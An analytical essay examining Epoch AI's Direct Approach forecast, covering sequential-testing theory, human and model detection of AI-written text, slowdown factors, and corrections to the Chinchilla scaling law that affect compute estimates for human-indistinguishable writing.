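For small steps, one can calculate how much the lengths of individual trials vary. If an ideal judge needs 1,000 tokens on average to identify a model with 90% confidence, one trial in ten ends within about 300 tokens, half end within about 780, and one in ten lasts more than about 2,000. Measuring k-performance therefore takes many trials, because the length of a single trial is a poor estimate of the average.

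The variation also means that a model doesn't reliably "pass" a task when its k-performance equals the task's length. K-performance is an average, and the ideal judge still reaches 90% confidence before the end of the task in about 63% of trials. As Barnett wrote, for any length k, a small enough divergence makes it impossible to distinguish the two sources reliably with fewer than k samples, but this requires a k-performance greater than k.

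A judge who must guess after reading the whole text does even better. After n tokens, the total has a mean of about nD and a variance of about 2nD, and the chance of a correct guess can be calculated from these.

| k-performance relative to the length of the text | Chance that an ideal judge guesses correctly at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 83% |
| 10 times as long | 62% |
| 100 times as long | 54% |

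If the grandmaster in the chess example were an ideal judge and the program made 40 moves in a game, the judge would reach 90% confidence in only about 1% of games. But a judge who had to give a verdict after every game would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If "indistinguishable" means that an expert can do no better than chance, the k-performance has to be far longer than the task, and the compute requirement is correspondingly higher than Barnett and Besiroglu calculate.

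### Language is not a series of coin flips

Tokens in a text depend heavily on one another, but the derivation so far has treated them as independent draws from a fixed distribution. The judge can still add up the evidence by using the probability of each token given the text before it. However, the average amount of evidence a token contributes is no longer the same value, D, at every position.

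Barnett and Besiroglu model language as a stationary and ergodic process to restore that assumption for long texts. In a stationary process, the statistics are the same at every position, so page 200 looks like page 1 on average. In an ergodic process, one sufficiently long sample reveals the statistics of the whole source. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* gives an example of a source that isn't ergodic, in which someone secretly picks one of two differently biased coins and flips only that one. Even a very long sequence of flips shows only the chosen coin's bias, not the average of the two. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as having, in effect, only one speech, so any very long stretch of it resembles part of any other.

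If both properties hold, the average loss over a single long text approaches the loss over the whole source, by the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem. The total evidence after k tokens is then close to kD, so Barnett and Besiroglu reuse the formula for independent draws. *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky's (2024) survey of Gary Lorden's work, cites a 1981 result by Tze Leung Lai that gives this step some independent support. Lai proved that Wald's test remains close to optimal for dependent observations if the average evidence per observation settles quickly enough on a constant. But his result applies in the limit of very small error rates, and the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem applies in the limit of very long texts, so neither guarantees much about a judge who stops at 90% confidence after 13 tokens.

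Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that natural language is neither stationary nor ergodic, because a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back, but they think assuming that it is both may still be a useful approximation. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, finds the assumption reasonable but asks which texts the process is meant to cover. If it covers every text that people could or will write, no model has been trained on a fair sample of it.

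Written language resembles the secretly chosen coin because each text has one author, one subject and one genre, and a model may imitate some genres much better than others. Suppose that half of all texts are routine reports, on which a model's divergence is 0.01, and half are mathematical proofs, on which it is 0.19. The average divergence is 0.10, so the formula gives about 18 tokens. But the judge needs about 176 tokens for a report and 9 for a proof, an average of 92. The formula underestimates this average by a factor of five because the proofs account for most of the average divergence. It also overestimates the number of tokens needed for a proof by a factor of two. The error for a particular job therefore depends on whether the model imitates that job's texts better or worse than the text used to measure its loss. If it imitates them worse, the compute estimate is too low.

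Stationarity also fails within a single text. A model might write each page of a detective novel convincingly but name as the murderer a character who was abroad at the time of the crime. Such contradictions become possible only once the text is long, so the evidence per token can rise towards the end. If developers measure the loss on stretches much shorter than a novel, the contradictions hardly affect it. The formula then overestimates the model's k-performance, which again makes the compute estimate too low. The effect is likely to be largest for long pieces of work, which matter most for automation.

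### Human text and model text

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which of them produces the data. With the coins from the beginning of this account, evidence accumulates at 0.053 bits per flip if the 90% coin is being flipped and the alternative is the 80% coin, and at 0.064 bits if the coins are swapped. With a fair coin in place of the 80% coin, the two rates are 0.531 and 0.737 bits. The two rates get closer as the coins become more alike.

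A language model's training loss gives only one of the two rates at which a judge accumulates evidence about who wrote a text. Developers measure how well the model predicts human text, so the reducible loss is D(human‖model), the rate when a human is writing. When the model is writing, the rate is D(model‖human). Calculating this second rate would require the probability that a human would have written each token the model produced, and nobody knows those probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu's formulas contain both divergences, but the scaling law supplies only the first. Liu describes the second in terms of the human's loss at imitating the machine, and assumes that the two divergences are about equal once the model is close enough to human text.

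That assumption is reasonable if the model differs from people by many slight shifts in probability, but poor if the model sometimes writes things that people almost never write. Training heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something a human wrote, but hardly penalises it for putting a little probability on nonsense. An otherwise perfect model that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense has a loss only 0.01 nats per token higher than a perfect model's, yet about one in every hundred tokens it writes is nonsense. D(model‖human) is therefore probably larger than D(human‖model) for a model straight out of training. If so, the judge needs less of the model's text than the training loss suggests, and the compute estimate is too low.

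Developers often make a model favour its most probable tokens when it writes, which removes much of the nonsense but also makes the text more uniform than a person's. This uniformity is another way the text diverges from human writing, and the training loss doesn't measure it.

### Stopping beyond the threshold

The third step of the derivation assumed that the judge stops exactly at a threshold. In practice, the last token usually pushes the total past it. Fischer and Ramdas call this overshoot, and note that people still use Wald's standard thresholds very often even though overshoot makes them inexact. By Wald's identity, for a given divergence, a higher average total at the end means the judge has read more tokens, so the formula underestimates the length.

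The effect is minor when the steps are small. With D at 0.001 and bell-shaped steps, the standard correction lengthens the average by less than 2%. With D at 0.14, a typical step covers about a quarter of the distance to the threshold, so the correction raises the average from 13 tokens to about 15.

A few very large steps can matter more. In 1970 Lorden proved an upper limit on the average overshoot when a running total crosses a single threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky give this limit as the average squared size of the steps towards the threshold, divided by the drift. Because the steps are squared, a rare but enormous step can add more to the limit than all the ordinary ones. The rare, obvious slips that worried Sempere produce steps of this kind, since one slip is enough to take the judge from near uncertainty to near certainty.

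An extreme example shows how much this could distort the estimate. Suppose a model writes exactly like a human, except that it makes a certain slip once every 1,000 tokens, while a human makes it once every million tokens. Seeing one slip multiplies the odds that the writer is the model by 1,000, far more than the factor of 9 the judge needs. Each token without a slip moves the odds very slightly towards the human.

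| Who is writing | Divergence per token (nats) | Tokens according to the formula | Actual average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.00099 | 1,770 | 2,200 |
| Model | 0.0059 | 300 | 890 |

When a human is writing, the judge has to read about 2,200 clean tokens before the odds reach 9 to 1. A slip usually ends the test sooner when the model is writing. The divergence for model text is six times as large as for human text. Putting this correct value into the formula gives an average of 300 tokens, but the true average is 890. The formula's estimate is too low because most of the evidence in a slip is more than the judge needs to decide.

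Barnett and Besiroglu would use the divergence from the training loss in both cases and get 1,770 tokens. That is about twice the true figure for a judge who reads only model text. Averaged over both possible authors, the true figure is about 1,540, so their estimate is only 15% too high, because the overshoot and the wrong divergence largely cancel out. Sempere was right to expect only a small error in the length of text, even in this example, which was built to violate the stopping assumption.

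## How human judges fall short of the ideal judge

If Liu's figure for GPT-4's divergence is right, an ideal judge could identify the model within about 13 tokens. People need far more text, and many never identify it at all. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with the slowdown factor, which multiplies the k-performance of every model. A larger factor therefore lets a cruder imitation pass.

### Two models of a slow reader

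Where the ideal judge adds the whole logarithm of each probability ratio to the running total, Barnett and Besiroglu suppose that a human judge adds only a fixed fraction of it:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(probability ratio) / s

Here s is the slowdown factor. If a human is twice as likely as the model to write a phrase, the ideal judge doubles the odds that the author is human, while a judge with s = 10 raises them by 7%.

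Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who gives full weight to whatever she notices but doesn't notice everything. Someone trying to spot a generated image may look for obvious flaws and ignore slight differences between pixels that would convince the ideal judge. If she notices one clue in ten, an "attending fraction" of 0.1, she gathers evidence at the same average rate as a judge with a slowdown of 10. They treat the two models as interchangeable and use the slowdown model.

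The two judges would behave differently in an experiment, though. With s = 10, the judge who underweights every clue says she is 90% sure when the true odds are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1, so she is practically never wrong. Sempere found this irritating in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, because people could notice their slowdown, estimate it and update faster. The judge who misses nine clues in ten is right 90% of the time when she says 90%, and she can't correct for clues she never saw. A slowdown that persists with practice therefore makes sense only if the judge notices just one clue in s. She then needs 1.76s/D tokens on average to reach 90% confidence.

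Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of s because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell real text from generated text. Epoch AI polled its own staff instead, and it calls s "perhaps the most subjective" of its parameters. The resulting distribution has a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. For GPT-4, these correspond to about 670, 120 and 3,600 tokens, so the poll left open whether a judge needs a paragraph or a whole article.

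### The proposed experiment

The word-by-word experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu designed could replace the poll. Volunteers stop reading once they are 90% sure who wrote the text, and the organisers reward both speed and calibration, so about 90% of the verdicts should be correct. Once the volunteers have had plenty of practice, the slowdown factor is the average length of text they read divided by the average length the ideal judge needs. Repeating the experiment with different models would test the prediction that this factor is constant.

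Liu doubts that the ideal judge's performance is easy to calculate. Nobody knows the probability that a human would write a rare phrase such as "technically fork", which may be missing from any collection of text. Barnett and Besiroglu can partly avoid this problem, because calculating the average length requires only the divergence and not the probability of each phrase, but they must trust the scaling law's estimate of the irreducible loss. Liu would instead have people distinguish two language models, or one model at two settings, since both sets of probabilities are then known exactly. Players would pay a little pretend money for each further character and eventually split their bankroll between the two candidates. This would cleanly measure a different skill, because people may be better or worse at telling two machines apart than at telling a machine from an expert.

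Nobody appears to have published results from either experiment. The available estimates come from studies that had other purposes.

### Liu's estimate from "Human or Not?"

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game from AI21 Labs that attracted more than 1.5 million people in its first month. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall, 60% of those with a bot and 73% of those with a person.

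Liu turns this into a slowdown factor as follows:

1. Each side sends about 30 to 50 tokens in a game.
2. Players are right 60% to 70% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 4 or 7 to 3. The natural logarithms of these odds are 0.41 and 0.85.
3. Dividing by the number of tokens gives about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token.
4. An ideal judge would gather 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so s lies between 5 and 14.

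The second step overstates the evidence. In 30% to 40% of games the player's evidence pointed the wrong way, and those games should count against the average. A better conversion uses the spread of the running total after n tokens as well as its drift, with D/s in place of D for a human judge. The share of correct verdicts then gives

s = nD / 2z²

where z is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has that share of its area. It is 0.25 for 60% correct, 0.52 for 70% and 1.64 for 95%. The formula is rough when single tokens carry a lot of evidence, but it allows a comparison between studies.

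The average of the players' success rates with bots and with humans is 66.5%, which gives a slowdown of 12 to 19. This average is safer to use than the overall success rate of 68%, because the published rates imply that only about four games in ten involved a bot, so a player who always answered "human" would have scored about 62% overall.

Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about expert judges. The players were untrained, and some of them pretended to be bots, which made the real humans harder to recognise. AI21 gave its bots personas, such as a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who makes spelling mistakes, supplied them with local news and imitated the delay of human typing. Liu's 0.14 nats measures how well GPT-4 predicts ordinary text, not how well it plays such a character. Several of the bots ran on other models, for which no estimate of training compute exists. If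 those models were further from human text than GPT-4, the true slowdown is higher. Players could also choose their questions, unlike a judge who only reads. When the conversation turned to geopolitical conflicts, they identified 68% of the bots. The guess at GPT-4's training compute matters least, because a threefold error would change the divergence by less than 20%.

### Readers with training or experience

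The experiment closest to the one Epoch proposed predates the proposal. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) showed people the first 16 tokens of a passage and asked whether a human or a machine had written it. They then roughly doubled the excerpt and asked again, repeating this up to 192 tokens. Half the passages came from the web and half from a version of GPT-2. Online workers were right only about half the time, even at full length. University students who had first gone through ten examples together were right 71.4% of the time, and the best of them 85% or more.

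Ippolito and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to separate the two kinds of text. Changing how GPT-2 chose its tokens affected the readers and the classifier in opposite ways. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula above to both scores.

| GPT-2 chose each token from | Students correct | Classifier correct | Text students need, relative to the classifier |
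| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 40 most likely tokens | 64% | 88% | 11 times as much |
| The likeliest tokens that together have 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% | 1.4 times as much |
| All tokens | 71% | 79% | 2 times as much |

Restricting the model to its 40 most likely tokens at each step removes the odd word choices that people notice, but it makes common words too frequent, which the classifier detects and people don't. The classifier isn't an ideal judge, so these ratios are not slowdown factors. Still, the ratio grows from 1.4 to 11 when only the sampling changes, which is hard to reconcile with a single constant slowdown factor.

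Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, ran a game in which the player decides when to stop, as in Epoch's design. Each passage began with human writing, appeared one sentence at a time, and usually switched to a language model at some point. Players had to stop at the first machine-written sentence. In 21,646 attempts they found it 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. As a check, the researchers included passages that switched to an unrelated news article. They expected these to be trivial, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 on them, against 2.08 overall. People evidently miss a lot of obvious evidence. Students who received a detailed guide and extra credit for points improved with practice, while students who received credit just for taking part did not.

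Some people are much better than others at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each batch had 30 articles from American publications and 30 that a model had written to the same titles. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of GPT-4o's articles but also labeled about half of the human articles as AI-written. Five readers who often used the models for writing caught 93% and mislabeled 3% of the human articles, without training or feedback. They also had little trouble with articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or, with one exception, by OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model that was new to them all. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 180 articles in the three batches.

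The table converts these results into slowdown factors. It assumes a divergence of 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4o, the same as for GPT-4, and about 0.5 for GPT-2, from Liu's formula. It also assumes that the articles in Russell and colleagues' study were 500 to 1,000 words long.

| Judges | Correct, averaged over human and AI text | Implied slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players of "Human or Not?" | 66.5% | 12 to 19 |
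| Online workers, GPT-2 | about 50% | No finite value |
| Trained students, GPT-2 | 71% | about 160 |
| Best trained students, GPT-2 | at least 85% | at most 45 |
| Inexperienced readers, GPT-4o | 52% | Over 10,000 |
| Experienced readers, GPT-4o | 95% | 18 to 36 |

The experienced readers are closest to the practised volunteers Barnett and Besiroglu had in mind. These readers' true factor may be lower than the table shows, because they may have decided well before the end of an article. Epoch's median of 53 therefore looks somewhat high for them, but it was a reasonable guess. A bigger problem is that experience changes the factor several hundredfold, so a forecast depends heavily on which humans are the judges.

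It is also unclear whether experts in the subject are the right judges. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers several studies in which professionals judged texts from their own field. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI-written mental-health advice from an expert's. The judges who did well in Russell and colleagues' study were experts in how language models write. Barnett and Besiroglu's argument requires a judge who knows both how language models write and the work itself, and no study in the table tested such a judge.

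Their definition allows the judge tools, and the best tool is now another language model. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a simple instruction and one document, 751 words long on average. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. By the same arithmetic, that is about 16 nats of evidence per document, or a slowdown factor of about nine if the divergence were still 0.14. The experienced human readers got about 5 nats per article. Models gained this ability recently. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged authorship correctly only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

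Programs that work directly with a language model's probabilities need even less text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) reports that its test levels off after 20 to 30 tokens of news or creative writing and 50 to 100 tokens of factual text. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), more text helps less after about 75 to 100 tokens. These lengths are not far above the 13 tokens that the theory gives for GPT-4.

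### Why a model may be easier to spot than its training loss implies

All these slowdown factors depend on a divergence derived from the training loss, which doesn't reflect how developers make a model favour probable tokens. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that the usual sampling settings, which rule out unlikely tokens, would exclude 8% to 18% of the tokens human writers choose.

This alone would let the ideal judge identify a model with a perfect training loss. A human author would use an excluded token about once every 6 to 12 tokens, and a single one would prove to the judge that the text was human. A model would never use one, so each token it wrote would add between 0.08 and 0.20 nats of evidence for the machine, and the odds would reach 9 to 1 after 11 to 26 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu's formula gives a perfect model an infinite k-performance, but with these settings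 the true figure for an ideal judge is below 30 tokens, and no amount of training compute would raise it. Human judges would still need many more tokens, because they are poor at noticing that rare words are missing, as the students' 64% in the table on GPT-2 shows.

Post-training also adds habits to a model's writing. In Russell and colleagues' study, 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah. The experienced readers referred to vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, and they knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". These habits also differ between developers. Desai and colleagues found that the best models could identify the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google systems. The formula gives the same result for two systems with the same training loss, even if their habits differ.

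So the true divergence of GPT-4o's articles from human ones is probably well above 0.14. If it were 0.5, the experienced readers' slowdown would be 64 to 128 instead of 18 to 36. The experiments measure only D/s, the rate at which people gather evidence, so they can't separate the divergence D from the slowdown s. A forecaster who takes s from a post-trained chatbot and applies it to a pure imitator will overrate human judges and overestimate the compute needed to fool them.

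### Evidence read the wrong way

Sempere suspected that people sometimes take evidence as pointing to the wrong author, in addition to reading it slowly. There is now good support for this from the game "Human or Not?", where many players treated typing errors as a sign of a human, although the developers had told some bots to make them. Jannai and colleagues report that in 26,000 conversations where somebody commented on spelling, players identified only 54.7% of the bots, compared with 60% overall.

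Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Without feedback, people did worst when they were most confident, and at the highest confidence level they scored below chance. They tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. By the formula, feedback on 17 pairs let people extract about eight times as much evidence from texts of the same length. Practice couldn't produce this gain if people always attended to a fixed fraction of the evidence, but it could if they started with wrong beliefs and gave them up.

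A slowdown factor cannot represent a judge's mistaken beliefs about which way clues point. Even an infinite factor only lowers her accuracy to 50%, yet readers of poetry in one experiment cited by *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) scored 46.6%, and judges in Jones and Bergen's later tests picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person. If all clues are equally strong and a judge misreads a quarter of them, she gathers evidence at half the normal rate. If she misreads half, she learns nothing, and if she misreads more than half, she becomes surer of the wrong answer the longer she reads. A model could pass as human with such a judge at any length, even if its text were not close to human text.

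Even experienced readers can be fooled. The exception in Russell and colleagues' study was a reader who caught every article by Claude but only 17% of those by o1-pro. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them. A judge's factor can therefore change sharply from one model to the next even when the judge hasn't changed.

Epoch's experiment would expose most of these shortcomings, because volunteers who misread evidence would not be right 90% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. But the experiment would need a lot of feedback and many trials. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), where people judged news items in sequence, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30 as people tired. Overall, they could not reliably recognise machine-written news.

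### What the judge leaves unread

The most serious objection to the slowdown factor is that it implies a text can pass a human judge while carrying far more evidence than the ideal judge needs. A text that just passes a judge with a slowdown of s is 1.76s/D tokens long on average, and each token carries D nats of evidence, so the total is 1.76s nats for any model. At Epoch's median slowdown of 53, this is about 93 nats, or odds of more than 10⁴⁰ to 1 for the ideal judge. At the 15th and 85th percentiles, it is 17 and 510 nats.

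Allowing for a slowdown of 53 means that a model needs a divergence only six times smaller than GPT-4's, instead of 320 times smaller, to pass as a human expert throughout a 4,000-token article.

Whether that is reasonable depends on where the 93 nats come from. They could come from about 4,650 choices between equally good words, where a human would pick the first word 55% of the time and the model 45%, and nobody would mind the difference. But they could also come from 53 decisions about method in a single paper, which would be worthless if an expert gets each decision right 90% of the time and the model gets it wrong 90% of the time. The slowdown factor is the same in both cases, so the compute estimate is an upper bound only if the differences the judge misses don't affect the work.

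Many of the differences that human judges miss may not affect the quality of the work. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that people notice errors of meaning more easily, while classifiers pick up statistical quirks. One such quirk, an excess of common words, does little harm in a scientific paper. But AI and human texts also differ in content. *StoryScope* (2026) found that a program could tell AI fiction from human fiction using only narrative choices, with over 97% of the performance it had when it also used other features. Desai and colleagues included texts in which people had written up a model's ideas in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of these texts, although Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Evidence of a model's involvement can therefore remain after a human has rewritten every sentence, though the model's ideas aren't necessarily worse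 for being different, and judges can compare their quality directly.

The experienced readers mostly looked at wording, and factual accuracy was not an important clue for them. Someone who identifies a model by its adjectives may have a low slowdown factor and still overlook a wrong dose. A more useful measurement for the bound would be how much text a specialist needs to notice errors that would spoil the work, which could be tested by planting such errors in real papers. Letting the judge use a detector like Gemini 4 Carbon would also reduce the unread evidence, from 93 nats to about 16 on the rough estimate above. To pass, a model would then need a divergence about a sixth as large, which would make the bound safer but raise the compute estimate.

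## How much training compute the imitation would take

A model can pass as human through a text of a given length only if its divergence from human writing, in nats per token, is at most 1.76s divided by the number of tokens in the text, where s is the slowdown factor. To estimate the compute required, a forecaster has to choose the length and predict how quickly the divergence shrinks as training runs grow.

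### Why a scientific paper

Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific research as a task whose automation would transform the economy. Epoch AI thinks cheap automated research would probably greatly speed up economic growth. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch also considers automating science the most likely way for software alone to become transformative, and writing papers "the hardest bottleneck" to automating it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore base the threshold on the length of a scientific paper.

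Epoch took the average length of a paper from a 2019 analysis of 120 million papers by Fire and Guestrin, who found an average of 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, that is 4,200 words, or 5,600 tokens. (Epoch's footnote inverts the ratio, giving 0.75 tokens per word, but the result is right.) Barnett's range in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* was 3,000 to 10,000 words, or roughly 4,000 to 13,000 tokens.

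Epoch's staff settled on a lognormal distribution for their forecast, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Its median is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the 5,600 in an average paper. Convergence Analysis suggests that a judge might reasonably want to read more than one paper before accepting that a model is as good as a scientist.

An objection that is harder to answer is that the thinking behind a result may be far longer than the text that reports it. Suppose a researcher spends a working year, or 2,000 hours, on a paper and thinks at the speed of speech, about 150 words a minute. Her thoughts would run to 18 million words, or 24 million tokens, more than 4,000 times the length of the paper. One reader of Barnett's post estimated that people take one million to ten million times as long as a model to produce a paper, which also suggests that people don't compose papers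 in one pass.

Barnett defined the relevant length as the stretch over which the most complex reasoning in a task emerges. This partly answers the objection, because nobody keeps a year of thought in mind at once. Researchers work in shorter stretches and connect them with notes, data files and drafts. But nobody has measured how long those stretches are, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be as long as a journal article. Barnett and Besiroglu called the choice of length "extremely speculative" and thought it might add more uncertainty than the scaling law.

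### From loss to compute

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

where L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss of a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss of a model that has seen too little text. Together these two terms are the reducible loss, which stands in for the divergence. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

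A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. The best compromise follows in four steps:

1. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute is C = 6NT.
2. With C fixed, increasing N by 1% means reducing T by about 1%. The loss is lowest when the gain from one exactly offsets the harm from the other, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/T^β.
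3. Solving for N gives N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). T is then C/6N.
4. Putting N and T back into the law makes both reducible terms proportional to 1/C^(αβ/(α+β)). With the published values the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or 0.154.

The lowest reducible loss for a given amount of compute is therefore about 1,070/C^0.154, the formula Liu uses. Dividing 1.76s by it gives the k-performance:

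k ≈ 0.0016 × s × C^0.154

Because the exponent is small, 100 times the compute only doubles k, and ten times the k takes about 3 million times the compute. The relationship between compute and k-performance is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, as they are on Barnett and Besiroglu's chart. Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship linear, and Convergence Analysis repeats this, but in an ordinary linear relationship, ten times the k would take only ten times the compute.

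For a paper of 5,600 tokens and 90% confidence, the requirements are as follows.

| Slowdown factor | Largest divergence allowed (nats per token) | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0031 | 1 × 10³⁶ | 50 billion |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ | 1 million |
| 250 | 0.078 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 40 |

Barnett's central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP corresponds to slowdown factors between about 14 and 85 at this length.

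Small changes to the other assumptions matter almost as much. Doubling the required length multiplies the compute by about 90. If the judge wants 99% confidence instead of 90%, they have to read 2.6 times as much before deciding. A less accurate model can then go undetected for the length of the paper, which reduces the compute by a factor of about 460. If "indistinguishable" means that a judge who has read the whole paper guesses correctly only 62% of the time, k has to be ten times the length of the paper, and the middle figure in the table rises from 2 × 10³¹ to 7 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

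For a 4,000-word paper and a slowdown of 10, Liu calculates about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The first row of the table is about 25 times higher, although it uses the same law and slowdown. The whole difference comes from a slightly longer paper and a more exact stopping rule.

The next table keeps the slowdown at 53 and changes the length.

| Required length (tokens) | What it represents | Training compute (FLOP) |
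| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | Bottom of Epoch's 80% range | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 5,600 | Average paper | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 21,000 | Median of Epoch's distribution | 1 × 10³⁵ |
| 222,000 | Top of Epoch's 80% range | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 24 million | A year of thought, on the rough estimate above | 10⁵⁵ |

Moving from the average paper to Epoch's median raises the compute requirement by a factor of more than 5,000. Epoch's 80% range for length alone covers 13 orders of magnitude of compute, and its range for the slowdown factor has a similar effect. So the result depends mostly on the two quantities that Epoch had to estimate by polling its own staff.

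### A corrected scaling law

The scaling law is the main input to the Direct Approach and rests on hundreds of training runs, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published version was wrong. Barnett was also an author of that paper, so the correction came from the people who devised the Direct Approach.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways, and the formula above comes from the third. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from a chart in the paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss to within about 0.01 from the dot's colour. They set aside five runs in which the model was trained on very little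 text for its size, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

They found two faults. First, the paper rounds β to 0.28, but comments left in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the data term by about 13%. Second, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped before it found the best values, because it averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

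The published formula had already shown signs of error. It recommended about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model the size of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team built to demonstrate their results. But the team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their other two methods, and the new fit also recommends about 20. The published error margins were also so narrow that obtaining them would have required some 600,000 training runs.

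With the corrected values, the reducible loss is about 2,710/C^0.178. The next table shows the recalculated training compute for a 5,600-token paper with each set of parameters.

| Version of the law | E | Exponent of C | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.154 | 1 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.155 | 6 × 10³⁵ | 1 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
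| Replication | 1.82 | 0.178 | 2 × 10³³ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Replication with the five outliers | 1.89 | 0.196 | 8 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The replication cuts the middle figure about 120-fold, and including five more of the 245 runs cuts it another 11-fold. Convergence Analysis reran Epoch's forecast with each set of new values and got earlier dates both times.

The last column can also be checked against GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the judge's slowdown were 250, then according to the replication GPT-4 should have been able to pass for a human through nearly a whole paper. But the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study recognised nearly all of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, even though the articles were much shorter than a paper, so a slowdown of 250 is far too high for a good judge.

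Part of the 120-fold reduction is an artefact of keeping the slowdown factor fixed. The replication also lowers the estimate of GPT-4's divergence, from 0.14 to about 0.084 nats per token. The experiments on human judges measure only the ratio of divergence to slowdown, so a lower divergence means that the judges were better than they seemed. It is safer to start from how much GPT-4 text a judge needs and use the law only to extrapolate from there. By the formula, the experienced readers needed about 230 to 450 tokens. Stretching this to 5,600 takes between 3 × 10³² and 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the published exponent, and between 3 × 10³¹ and 1 × 10³³ with the corrected one. The correction then lowers the requirement by a factor of only 10 to 20. (GPT-4o's habits from post-training probably make these figures too high for a pure imitator.)

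Epoch's page on its calculator gives A as 306, but Besiroglu and colleagues report Hoffmann's value as 406.4. The 306 looks like a misprint. Using it would cut the middle figure by a little more than half, which is a small change by the standards of this calculation.

How the calculator allows for errors in the law matters more. It draws α and β from bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05, and A and B from bell curves with a standard deviation of 25, apparently all independently. Changing β alone by one standard deviation moves the middle figure to 6 × 10²⁸ or 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But it also changes the predicted data term at 100 billion tokens from 0.34 nats to 0.10 or 1.21. Hoffmann's team measured the losses of models trained on about that much text, and their results rule out errors this large. Fits with a higher β also have a higher B to compensate, as in the replication, where B is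 2,085. Some of the width of Epoch's distribution therefore comes from curves that don't fit the known data.

### Extrapolating far beyond the data

The largest model in Hoffmann's data had about 16 billion parameters and the longest run used 500 billion tokens, so no run can have taken much more than 5 × 10²² FLOP. The middle figure from the replication is more than 3 million times that, and the middle figure from the published law is about 400 million times that.

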